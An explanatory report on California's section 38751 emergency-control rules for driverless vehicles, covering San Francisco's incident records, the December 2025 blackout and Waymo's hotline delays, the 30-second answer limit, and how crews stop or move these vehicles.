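# Emergency-services control of driverless vehicles: the rules, how companies comply and how the rules are enforced

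## Why rules on emergency control exist and which vehicles they cover

Emergency-control rules for driverless vehicles let police officers, firefighters and paramedics direct these vehicles. They require the company responsible for a vehicle to answer when a crew calls, to stop or move the vehicle on request, and to keep the rest of its fleet away from a fire or a crime scene. A vehicle is "driverless" here if an automated system drives it on a public road with no human operator on board, even if it carries passengers. California's rules took effect on 1 July 2026 and set unusually exact time limits, including 30 seconds to answer a call. They grew out of problems that San Francisco fire crews had with driverless cars in 2022 and 2023, when Cruise, then part of General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, were operating there.

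### What replaces the person at the wheel

A firefighter can use a wave, a raised palm or a row of cones to quickly ask a driver to move, stop or stay out of the street. If the driver misreads the signal, the firefighter can shout through the window.

With nobody at the wheel, the software has to recognise sirens, hand signals, cones and tape. If it doesn't, the crew has to telephone the company or use the car's intercom to ask an employee, who may be miles away, to move or stop the car. Some crews have instead stopped cars by force. One San Francisco crew wedged chocks against a tyre, and another broke a window. To keep driverless cars out of an area, responders have to contact the company, because the officer at the corner has no driver to turn back. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, written on behalf of San Francisco's fire, police and transport departments, Nicholson, Luttropp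 and colleagues (2023) pointed out that someone directing traffic cannot safely leave an intersection to talk to a remote adviser about one car.

Much of the trouble comes from how these vehicles stop. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A vehicle enters this condition when a part has failed or when it has reached the limits of the places and conditions it can drive in. Stopping is sensible for most faults, but the definition doesn't cover where the vehicle stops, so a car that halts diagonally across two lanes in front of a fire engine can meet it. City and County of San Francisco (2023) raised this objection in a letter to the federal road safety agency, saying that many of the stops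 its residents reported created unusual hazards, whether or not they counted as minimal risk conditions. The city had also learned that some cars that looked stuck were not in a minimal risk condition by Cruise's own definition, but were slow to respond to something in the street.

The employee on the line with an emergency crew may be a remote assistant or a remote driver. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, and can tell the system to stop the vehicle as a fallback, but the system keeps doing the driving. A remote driver steers, brakes, accelerates and changes gear from a distance, in real time. If a firefighter wants a car moved ten feet further back, a remote assistant can only propose the move, and the software must carry it out. A remote driver could move the car directly, as long as the connection held.

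San Francisco reported that crews often could not speak to a Cruise car's remote adviser from outside the car, and then had to pass their request through the city's emergency radio system. It said the adviser might need several exchanges with the driving software before the car moved, and that a passenger trying to influence the car added more communication.

### San Francisco's records of 2022 and 2023

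In late May 2022, managers in San Francisco's emergency department began to notice 911 calls about driverless cars stopped in traffic lanes, and the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) started to compile them. SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023) reports 92 separate incidents between 29 May and 31 December 2022, lasting from minutes to hours. In about 15 per cent of them, several Cruise cars had stopped together. For three incidents, the agency worked out how long public transport was stopped: about 7 minutes, at least 13 minutes and about 21 minutes.

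Reports then climbed. *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (Tumlin, Chang and Hillis, 2023) lists monthly totals for both companies of 24 in January 2023, 29 in February, 93 in March and 87 in April. By 7 August the city had almost 600 reports in all.

Only a fraction of these involved emergency crews, and the best evidence for those is the forms that firefighters filled in. Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, reported about 55 such forms by early August 2023, most of them written since May. In June the fire department stopped using its "Unusual Occurrence" form for these incidents and created one titled "Autonomous Vehicle Incident".

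The earliest case in the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2023), a collection of these forms, dates from 5 April 2022. Engine 12 was on its way to a fire at about four in the morning when it found a garbage truck stopped in its lane. The engine would normally have gone round the truck, but a Cruise car with nobody in the driver's seat came up the opposite lane and stopped beside it. The engine could not pass until the garbage collector ran over and moved his truck.

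Later forms often give times. The table sets out the clearest of them from 2023, with two July cases from the city's letter.

| Date | What happened | Time the crew or city recorded | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Cruise car stopped on a hose line at a street fire | 5 more minutes after the officer reached an operator by intercom | The operator moved it |
| 18 April | Cruise car stopped ten feet behind an engine at a working fire | About 10 minutes | It drove off without help |
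| 20 April | Cruise car crept towards firefighters and hoses until a crew chocked a wheel | About 8–10 minutes with the company on the line | The operator backed it out while an officer held traffic |
| 6 May | Cruise car stood behind a battalion chief's vehicle | 20 minutes | It pulled out without help and narrowly missed a firefighter |
| 30 May | Waymo car stopped beside an alarm call | About 6 minutes | It reversed and turned round |
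| 5 June | Waymo car blocked Engine 2 inside its station during an emergency call | Over 2 minutes | It moved while a firefighter sat inside talking to Waymo |
| 7 June | Waymo car blocked Engine 2 again, during a medical call | Over 8 minutes | Someone put it into manual mode |
| 26 July | Cruise car entered an active fire scene | 30 minutes | Cruise directed it out remotely |
| 28 July | Cruise car partly blocked a lane by a parked fire truck | 17 minutes | The crew reported it clear |

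Even when emergency crews reached a person at the company, they could not always get the car moved. A faster answer would have fixed the problem on 26 April, when a crew pounded on a Cruise car for a couple of minutes before the window came down. But on 25 April a truck crew on a narrow street quickly reached Waymo's monitor and told him to pull the car into a driveway. He said that he understood, but the car stayed where it was, and the truck backed out to find another route. On 29 April a firefighter sitting in the driver's seat of a Waymo car asked to park it out of the way. The company's representative refused and said that a technician would have to come. On 9 May an attendant gave much the same answer to an officer whose truck could not back into its own station. A rule about answering the telephone would have done little for these last three crews, who needed either someone who could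 make the car move or permission to move it themselves.

The records are weak as statistics because they are complaints, and their number depends on who bothers to complain. The city thought it was missing most incidents, since a police officer or school crossing guard working in a junction does not stop to write a report. Some of the rise in 2023 may also be due to more frequent reporting. On the form for 26 April, a senior fire officer wrote that he believed many incidents were going unreported, and told battalion chiefs to make sure that crews wrote them up. Nobody outside the companies could turn the counts into a rate, because Cruise and Waymo kept the relevant mileage confidential and Cruise withheld how long its stops lasted. About 62 per cent of the Cruise reports with a known time came between seven in the evening and midnight, but Tumlin and colleagues could not tell whether the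 cause was darkness, paid passenger service or the hours at which the cars were out.

The times are also estimates by busy people. Some start when the car stopped and others when the crew got through to the company, so an average would mean very little. The city was a party to the dispute and wrote most of these documents to persuade regulators to slow the companies down.

Fifty-odd forms is a small number compared with the fire department's workload; Engine 3 alone answers about 9,100 calls a year. In at least four of the 2023 cases, the call turned out to be a false alarm, or commanders cancelled it, before the delay could matter. The records do not show that driverless cars were a leading cause of late fire engines. But enough officers separately reported being blocked that it is hard to doubt that crews sometimes had no way to move a car for five, ten or twenty minutes. The case for the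 rules rests on crews' inability to move these cars and on the expectation that fleets would grow.

### From Assembly Bill 1777 to section 38751 and the DMV's rules

California's first driverless rules already required companies to have a law enforcement interaction plan (a document telling officers how to deal with the vehicle) and a communication link between the vehicle and a remote operator, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). Neither requirement gave firefighters the power to direct a vehicle.

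Phil Ting, who represented San Francisco in the State Assembly, introduced Assembly Bill 1777 in January 2024. An early draft on LegiScan, a site that tracks legislation, was much narrower than the eventual law. It added items to the list a company had to certify when applying for a permit: that the vehicle could communicate two-way with nearby responders, could comply with "geofencing protocols" (instructions about areas to avoid), and displayed a telephone number that someone monitored at all times. The state highway patrol was to check that each model responded properly to lights and sirens. The draft set no time limits and did not explain what the person answering the telephone had to be able to do.

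The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), in its 16 May version, is designed differently. It puts the emergency duties in a new section of the Vehicle Code, 38751, and sets limits of 30 seconds for reaching a human operator and two minutes for directing a fleet away from an area. The operator must also be able to disable the vehicle, move it, or let the responder move it. This last requirement addresses the complaint in the fire department's forms from late April and May.

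Legislators changed the text again before passing it. Among other changes, they dropped a provision for a device to signal, at a distance of at least 100 feet, that the vehicle was staying in place or following a responder's direction. They added a duty to give police and firefighters access to the manual override in vehicles that have one. They also replaced "disable" with "immobilize" and "move the autonomous vehicle" with "cause the autonomous vehicle to move". The latter seems to fit a remote assistant better, since an assistant never drives.

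The list of people who may use the powers also changed. The May version named traffic control officers, but the final one names dispatchers, peace officers and first responders, and says the list is "not limited to" them. San Francisco relies on civilian parking control officers to hold the perimeter around fires, and whether they qualify now depends on how broadly that phrase is read.

The Legislature passed the bill on 31 August 2024. In a press release carried by Publicnow (2024), Ting called it a direct response to San Francisco's experience. In the same release, Darius Luttropp, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, welcomed "critical first steps" and said he expected more work to follow. The bill became law on 27 September 2024, with its emergency duties due to start on 1 July 2026.

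The DMV then had to write regulations that fitted the statute. It took comments on its first proposal from 25 April to 9 June 2025, on a revised text from 3 to 18 December 2025, and on a second revision from 21 January to 5 February 2026. The most significant change concerned the avoidance area, the zone that an emergency official closes to a fleet. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, from the first round, defined it as a place where autonomous vehicles could not operate until the public agency let travel resume. Commenters replied that this went beyond the statute, which requires a company to *direct* its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The DMV agreed, and its December text replaced the ban with a duty to issue that direction. A company therefore does not breach the two-minute rule merely because a car strays into the area after the company has sent the instruction, as it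 might well have done under the first draft.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records other concessions. After companies complained that the proposed requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers did not match industry practice, the department aligned both definitions with SAE J3016, the engineering standard that the industry uses for its terms. It also copied the statute's definitions of an emergency and an emergency geofencing message.

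The California DMV adopted the rules on 28 April 2026. Its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), still described the avoidance area as one that vehicles may not enter, which is closer to the abandoned draft than to the adopted definition. Some of the new rules applied at once, but the emergency response provisions came into force on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, 2026), the same day as the statute.

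### Whom section 38751 binds

The duties fall on the manufacturer, which in California means the company that equips a vehicle with the driving system and holds the state permit for it. This can be a software firm that has never built a car. The duties apply whether the permit is for testing or for deployment, the stage after testing. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment to include selling or leasing the vehicles, carrying passengers and hauling goods for a fee.

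According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the section applies only to manufacturers of vehicles "that operate without a human operator physically present in the vehicle", whether or not there are passengers. It does not cover a test car with an employee behind the wheel, which is reasonable because a firefighter can talk to the employee. The May 2024 version would have covered a car able to drive itself even when somebody sat in the driver's seat. The sentence describes manufacturers, and many of them run cars both with and without operators. It most naturally means that only the cars with no operator on board need the equipment, but the wording leaves some doubt.

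Commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, which include large delivery trucks as well as articulated lorries, are partly exempt. Their manufacturers do not have to fit the two-way voice device, give emergency crews access to a manual override or train them to use it, or certify compliance before the DMV renews or expands a permit. They must still staff the emergency telephone line with someone who can stop the truck or get it moved, and they must respond to geofencing messages.

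This exemption had almost no practical effect when the bill passed, because California did not allow autonomous vehicles of that weight on its roads. The April 2026 regulations lifted that ban. The statute leaves it to the DMV, in consultation with the highway patrol, to write separate rules for how heavy trucks and emergency crews interact. Passenger transportation vehicles cannot use the exemption, so a large driverless bus would presumably have to meet all the duties.

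### Which body does what

Two state agencies, the city and a federal agency all had some part in San Francisco's problem, but in 2023 none had clearly taken charge of it.

The DMV decides whether a driverless vehicle may be on the road. It issues testing and deployment permits, approves the operational design domain (the places and conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself), and can restrict or suspend a permit. It also administers section 38751 of the Vehicle Code.

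A company that wants to charge passengers also needs authority from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates carriers for hire. In 2023 the commission's staff shared the city's worries about emergency scenes but pointed to the DMV's approval of where and when Cruise could drive. San Francisco's lawyers answered that the commission had its own duty to protect the public, and that the DMV's approval limited what Cruise could do commercially but did not oblige the commission to allow all of it. On 10 August 2023 the commission still approved paid service by Cruise with no limits on area, hours or fleet size, according to the motion that SFMTA and other city bodies filed to halt it. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October. AB 1777 put the emergency duties in the Vehicle Code, which made them conditions of driving on the road, so they bind a company whether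 or not it carries paying passengers.

Cities supply the emergency crews but have the least authority over the vehicles. San Francisco could protest, collect reports and write parking tickets, but it could not attach conditions to a permit, and state law at the time gave its police no way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation. The new rules give local officials two direct powers: dispatchers and officers can send geofencing messages to a company, and police can issue a notice of noncompliance when one of its vehicles appears to break a traffic law.

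The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, sets safety standards for vehicle design, decides requests for exemptions from them and collects crash reports. Those reports do not cover a car that blocks a fire engine without touching it. San Francisco told NHTSA in August 2023 that it knew of no state or federal agency collecting data on such hazards. *Bay Area lawmakers want Cruise and Waymo turn over safety data* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2023) describes a letter of 19 September in which Bay Area members of Congress Kevin Mullin and Nancy Pelosi urged the agency to gather figures on interference with emergency crews, lane blockages and vehicles that staff had to retrieve. The division of California's Vehicle Code that contains section 38751 provides that NHTSA's regulations prevail where state and federal rules conflict, so a federal standard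 on emergency access could displace parts of the state's scheme.

### The duties in brief

Under the statute and the DMV's regulations, the company behind a driverless vehicle has to:

- answer when an emergency official calls;
- stop the vehicle or move it as the official directs;
- keep its fleet away from the area of an emergency;
- remove a vehicle that has stalled in the way.

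## Answering emergency calls within 30 seconds

California requires companies to let emergency crews reach them through a telephone line, which suits a dispatcher away from the scene, and through a voice device in the vehicle, which suits a firefighter standing next to it. Section 38751 sets a 30-second limit for each but words the two limits differently.

### When the 30 seconds start and stop

The telephone line must be dedicated to emergency officials, free for public agencies, and open whenever one of the company's vehicles is on a public road. The text on FindLaw requires the company to ensure that a remote human operator picks up within 30 seconds. The section doesn't define when the 30 seconds begin. The most natural reading is that they begin when the call reaches the company's system, since the company can't control how fast a dispatcher dials or a network connects.

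An official must be "able to reach" an operator within 30 seconds "after making a request through the device", so if a firefighter presses a call button on the car, the time runs from the press and includes any delay while the car connects. The device must also let the two people "communicate effectively". A connection that opens immediately but can't be heard beside a running fire engine would presumably not comply.

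Neither limit is an average or a percentage target. The company must "ensure" the result, and the section makes no exception for a surge in calls. On a strict reading, the company breaches the section if an operator takes 31 seconds to answer a single call.

### Who answers, and what situational awareness means

The section uses the term "remote human operator" for the person who answers the call but doesn't define it. The California DMV matched the abilities it requires of both remote assistants and remote drivers to the statute, so apparently either could take the call and have the vehicle stopped or moved. The department first proposed requiring a permit for each remote assistant, but dropped the idea after companies objected that assistants don't drive and that staff turnover is high. Companies must keep records of assistants' driving licences, and remote drivers still need a permit.

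The operator must also have "situational awareness", another term that the section leaves undefined. On the telephone line, this covers all of the company's vehicles on public roads, because a dispatcher may call about any of them. Nobody can watch hundreds of cars at once, so the requirement makes sense only if it means that the operator can quickly find the car the caller describes and see its location, condition and surroundings. The company must continuously monitor every vehicle's status, which should supply that information. On the in-vehicle device, the operator needs to be aware only of that car. A well-designed system would identify it automatically, so the firefighter would not have to read out a number plate.

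### Menus, hold queues and staffing

A qualified human operator has to answer within 30 seconds, so an answer by a recorded menu does not meet the limit. A company could still use a menu or a hold queue if the caller reached the operator within that time.

The time limit is harder to apply when a person answers and then puts the caller on hold. If a receptionist picks up and transfers the call to someone who can see the cars, the 30 seconds should keep running, since the receptionist has neither the awareness nor the controls that the section requires. If a fully qualified operator picks up and says "please hold", the company has arguably met the wording of the telephone-line requirement, though hardly its purpose. That argument would be weaker for the device, because the official must be able to communicate effectively through it.

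Companies disclose little about how they staff and route these calls. Waymo (2026), answering questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, described a Remote Assistance group that handles requests from vehicles, a Rider Support team for passengers, and incident managers on duty around the clock who can call on more than 100 specialists. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the company employed 70 remote operators, some of them in the Philippines, for about 3,000 vehicles across the United States. That is about 43 vehicles per operator, or more at any one time if the 70 work in shifts.

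Some equipment was in use before the law required it. San Francisco firefighters could already talk to Waymo through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had also made its voice system available early, and the city's crews had used it, according to a December letter from SFMTA (2025) to the DMV.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

The statute had been enacted but was not yet in force when a fire at a substation of the electricity company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights over a wide area. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency management departments, gives the fullest account of what followed for emergency crews.

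Dispatchers sent firefighters to the substation at 2:18 p.m., and the first unit arrived two minutes later to find a stalled Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so that other units could get in.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total. The city said that a large majority of this time was spent on hold, though it could not document exactly how much. One staff member spent 53 minutes on a single call. The city said in its filing that most of that call was spent on hold, though press reports often describe all 53 minutes as hold time. If operators had answered every call within 30 seconds, the dispatchers would have waited at most 15 and a half minutes in total. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

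Two emergencies overlapped with the worst of the delay:

- **The ambulance near Natoma and 7th Streets.** Dispatchers sent it at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. Staff rang the hotline at 5:28 to ask Waymo to move the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- **The fire near Grant Avenue.** Dispatchers sent crews at 5:32 p.m. and told the companies at 5:32 and 5:37 to keep their cars out of the area. The first unit arrived at 5:36, but a Waymo car fully blocking Grant Avenue held up another. A dispatcher rang the hotline at 5:43, was on hold by 5:45 and was still on hold at 5:53.

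A 30-second answer would clearly have helped at Grant Avenue. Whether it would have helped in the ambulance case is less clear, because by the second call the staff were waiting for a technician to reach the car, and answering faster would not have shortened that wait.

This happened on an already busy day. The city's 911 operators took 3,978 calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785, and the fire department received 801 calls for service, compared with an average of 507. Most of the 911 calls had nothing to do with driverless cars, but dispatchers on hold with Waymo were unavailable to answer the public or support crews by radio.

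According to Waymo, its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer. The answer usually comes promptly, but from about 5 p.m. on 20 December the requests far exceeded their normal volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions until somebody got to them. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or return them to the depot. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

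The explanation fits the evening better than the afternoon. Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours, yet dispatchers began calling the hotline at about 3 p.m. The city did not publish the time of each call, so most may have come after 5 p.m. Waymo also said it began recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power.

The hotline had also failed earlier, on 8 June 2025, when the city had opened its emergency operations centre for another event. Dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. This earlier failure makes it difficult to attribute the one in December to the blackout alone.

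### How many cars stalled

Published counts of the stalled cars range from about 60 to more than 1,500, mostly because they measure different things. KQED reported more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), gave the same figure for stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing on the blackout. Both figures are too high to be counts of vehicles, since Waymo had only 829 in the affected area that day. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, more accurately reported "nearly 1,600 vehicle stoppages".

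| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. | Waymo |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help | Waymo |
| 62 | Cars that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved | KQED, from a Waymo spokesman |
| At least 63 | Manual retrievals | SFCTA |
| Up to 64 | Stops that ended in manual retrieval, which the city estimated as 4 per cent of 1,593 | SFMTA |
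| 42 | Separate incidents reported to the city between 2 p.m. and midnight | SFMTA |

One car could stop several times, and the 1,593 stops average about 1.9 for each of the 829 cars. Waymo has not published how many different cars stopped. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car later drove on by itself. In the rest, the car had to be retrieved. The counts of 62, 63 and 64 retrievals probably differ because of rounding and whether they include cars that emergency crews moved.

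The total of 1,593 probably overstates the effect of the dark signals. Waymo pointed out that the figure includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as a congested merge, and that only an expert review could determine whether a car had needed help. The company also said that its cars had successfully crossed 7,000 dark signals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

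The city's count of 42 incidents is probably too low, like its counts from 2023, but it is far more than the six the city found on the previous Saturday. About a fifth of the 42 incident reports mentioned emergency services, and a quarter involved several driverless cars. Seven mentioned blocked public transport, including one vehicle that was delayed by 41 minutes.

Waymo and the city also disagree about how often emergency crews had to move cars themselves. Waymo knew of two cases, while the city found at least four that first responders had documented. The most useful missing figure is how long the stops lasted. Waymo reports this to the state in confidence, and the city cannot see it.

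### How a queue gets out of hand

A simple calculation shows why waits can jump from seconds to most of an hour. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe Waymo's operation.

Suppose that ten people answer both calls from emergency crews and requests from vehicles, and that each contact takes four minutes. Each person can handle 15 contacts an hour, so the ten can handle 150. If 60 arrive an hour, the standard formula for call centres, which assumes that calls arrive at random and vary in length, implies that fewer than one caller in a hundred would wait at all.

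If 180 contacts arrive an hour and staff clear 150, the queue grows by 30 an hour. The wait passes 30 seconds within a few minutes of the overload starting. After three hours, 90 contacts are waiting and a new caller waits 36 minutes. If demand then drops to 60 an hour, the queue takes another hour to clear.

Suppose six of the 180 contacts come from emergency crews, about the hourly rate at which San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo. The company could organize the same ten staff in several ways.

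| Arrangement | Emergency crew's wait after three hours | Vehicle's wait after three hours |
|---|---|---|
| One queue for everything | 36 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Two of the ten answer only crews | Usually none; about 1 call in 18 waits over 30 seconds | 81 minutes |
| Crews go to the front of the shared queue | 24 seconds on average; nearly 3 calls in 10 wait over 30 seconds | About 38 minutes |
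| One queue, but vehicles send half as many requests | 8 seconds on average; about 1 call in 13 waits over 30 seconds | The same as the crew's |

Reserving two of the ten staff for crews' calls almost solves the problem for crews, but the cars then wait more than twice as long, and a crew may have to ring about any car that is waiting. Moving crews to the front of the queue still leaves some waiting too long, because when all ten staff are busy, one comes free every 24 seconds on average, and it often takes more than 30. The company could fix this by letting operators interrupt a vehicle's request to take a crew's call. Halving the number of vehicle requests stops the queue from growing, though some callers still wait too long when calls and requests happen to arrive close together. Combining fewer requests with two reserved staff would serve both crews and cars well.

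Emergency crews make few calls. San Francisco's 31 calls took 156 minutes over about five hours, including time on hold, which is roughly half of one person's time. A company could have covered them with a handful of people who did nothing else. Finding enough staff to handle the vehicles' own requests is more expensive, because those requests all rise together during a power outage.

Confirming that a junction is clear probably takes much less than the four minutes assumed in the example. A waiting car can also hold up the cars behind it and set off more requests, which the example doesn't count. Waymo hasn't explained whether the same people answer hotline calls and vehicle requests. At the hearing, though, it blamed the surge in vehicle requests for both the slow hotline and the slow remote assistance, so the two services must have been connected.

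### What Waymo changed, and the hearing of March 2026

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights, so that it could react sooner. It could also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there would have more information about the dead lights and send fewer requests (last row of the table).

A committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said the company took "full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening". He described software updates across the fleet, new procedures for power cuts and better staffing for major incidents. SFCTA's summary also lists more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to deal with first.

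These are sensible changes, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they are enough. Cooper could not say how many people Waymo had added for surges. The company also declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, asked how the city could rely on operators in the Philippines in an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, replied that their location had made no difference in December and that the company could add assistants as demand rose. Location probably matters less than the number of assistants, since one in California would have faced the same backlog. Jain's assurance that Waymo could add assistants as needed is harder to accept, because the December backlog built up for nearly an hour before the company suspended service.

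Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, told the supervisors that firefighters still could not always reach Waymo by phone. Waymo had four months left to meet the law's 30-second limit, and Mahmood called the gap between that limit and the 50-minute wait in December "massive".

### Response times since July 2026

No company or agency appears to have published answer times measured since the duty took effect on 1 July 2026. This was foreseeable from how the DMV wrote its rules. In June 2025, SFMTA (2025) complained that the draft largely repeated the statute on voice calls and did not require companies to submit data on whether they met the 30-second limit. The draft required companies to plan for lost or degraded connections with the vehicle and its passengers, including backup networks, but not for loss of the links that emergency crews use. A disaster that cuts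 the power may well disrupt mobile networks too.

The revised draft of December 2025 still relied on companies certifying their own compliance in permit applications. In its letter that month, SFMTA proposed remedying this with a monthly report showing how many emergency calls got through within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and how many took longer. The agency suggested that the DMV could hold back the expansion of companies with poor records.

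The law's first big test came three days after it took effect, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks and Waymo cars again stopped in traffic lanes. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the cars had ended up "blocking key streets" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). He also cited reports that the manual overrides had not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). The published accounts give no times for calls to the company that night, so it is unclear whether Waymo met the 30-second limit. Waymo responded that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and would keep working with city agencies.

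The fire department offers equally little evidence on timing. Mariano Elias, speaking for the department in ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), said it had 31 internal reports about driverless cars, which a deputy chief collects and raises with the company. Crews can also scan a QR code on a Waymo car to report that it is blocking them. "It does work at times, but other times, it doesn't," Elias said. Even a reliable QR code could not replace the voice device, because the statute requires the equipment to be in the vehicle, and a firefighter should not need a phone to use it.

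For now, an emergency agency that wants to know how fast a company answers would have to time its own calls, including those made from the vehicle, or make test calls.

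## Stopping or moving a driverless vehicle at the scene

Emergency crews usually want a driverless vehicle either to stay still, so that people can work around it, or to get out of the way. They can often stop a vehicle themselves but usually need the company's help to move one. Section 38751 sets no time limit for stopping or moving a vehicle, since its 30-second limit covers only reaching the operator. Companies' first responder interaction plans explain how to identify, contact, disable, enter, move and tow a vehicle.

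### What the remote operator must be able to do

According to the text on FindLaw, the remote operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle, allow an official to move it, or cause it to move as the official directs. If the "or" lets the company choose among these, an operator who could only stop cars would satisfy the section. That would not help a fire engine stuck behind a car that has already stopped, which was the usual complaint in San Francisco.

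The opposite reading, that every operator must be able to do all three, is hard to apply to a vehicle with no steering wheel, because an official at the scene may be unable to drive it. The most sensible reading is probably that the operator must be able to stop the vehicle and have at least one way of getting it moved. Two of the three listed abilities concern movement, and officials could hardly direct a vehicle if the company only had to be able to stop it. Still, the wording doesn't settle the point, and a company with weak remote controls could argue for the narrower duty.

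### Hand signals and cones

A hand signal is the quickest method when it works, because the crew doesn't have to call anyone. The driving software stays in control, so it has to detect the person, distinguish directing traffic from hailing a taxi, determine that the gesture is meant for this car, and find a path that follows it. If any of these steps fails, the car may keep driving or stop and wait for a remote assistant. Stopping is the safer of the two errors unless the officer was trying to clear the lane.

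Waymo (2024) listed "real-time response to first responder hand signals and directions" among features it had developed after research with emergency officials in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers its Jaguar I-PACE cars, more cautiously describes the car as designed to respond to "customary" instructions. Tesla claims in its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) that the Model Y cars in its taxi service respond to "clearly visible" hand signals and can follow paths marked by cones. The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released* quotes the same wording for the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat taxi. Neither Waymo's plan nor Tesla's lists gestures or gives a success rate.

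Emergency crews describe a less reliable system. In the cities where Waymo launched, they struggled with cars that blocked emergency vehicles, missed signals and broke simple traffic rules. The cars then began to improve, but in 2026 officials in Austin and San Francisco told *WIRED* that both the cars' behaviour and Waymo's handling of real emergencies had regressed, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*.

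This testimony doesn't include a count of bad encounters, and a growing fleet would produce more of them even if each car behaved as before. But the officials deal with these cars regularly, and San Francisco is one of the two cities whose officials Waymo had consulted about the features. EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, attributes many early robotaxi failures to a gap between the software's decisions and its interpretation of human signals. If that is right, better cameras alone won't prevent these failures, because a car can detect an officer clearly and still do the wrong thing.

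### Stopping a vehicle and keeping it stopped

An official who needs a vehicle stopped remotely contacts the operator, identifies the vehicle, asks the operator to immobilise it and waits for confirmation. The company then keeps control of the vehicle until it releases it. The voice link, the company's data connection to the car and the car's brakes all have to work. If the operator answers promptly, the exchange should take a minute or two, though this is an estimate. It would take longer if the operator were busy, a connection dropped or someone misread the number plate.

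Emergency crews don't always need the company's help to keep a driverless vehicle from moving. Waymo's Jaguar will not drive itself while any door is open, while it is in Park or while the parking brake is on. Nobody in the car can work the controls for Park or the parking brake during autonomous driving, so opening a door is the practical method. If the doors are locked, the crew can ask Waymo to unlock them, or break a window if they need to get in immediately. Tesla designed its cars to park when a cabin door stays open or a passenger's seat belt comes undone.

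A Waymo car will not drive itself away while a door is open, so a crew that has opened one must close it first. A passenger who leaves a door ajar could strand a car in the same way, so it is worth checking the doors before calling the company about a car that will not move.

Tesla also recommends "caging" the vehicle, which means blocking it in front, behind and to the sides with things that its cameras can see. A crew that can't reach Tesla should do this before touching the car. Caging depends on the software recognising the obstacles. Waymo and Tesla both tell crews to use chocks, which hold the wheels whatever the software does.

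Several truck companies fit a switch or button instead. Under Torc's *First Responder Quick Reference* (2026), if no Torc staff are present, the crew calls the company, blocks the wheels with chocks stored in the truck, and presses a yellow button on top of the dashboard to disable the driving system. PlusAI's *First Responder Interaction Plan* describes a red cutoff switch on the dashboard, and Gatik's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) has a section on an emergency-stop button. Some of Waymo's early Chrysler minivans also had such a button, according to Digital Trends.

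Keeping a vehicle stopped matters as much as stopping it. In May 2023, a Cruise car nearly hit a San Francisco firefighter when it pulled out after a long stop. Once autonomous mode is off in one of Tesla's driverless vehicles, only a company representative can turn it back on, after reviewing the incident. Bot Auto, a truck company, ends a truck's route for good after a safety stop.

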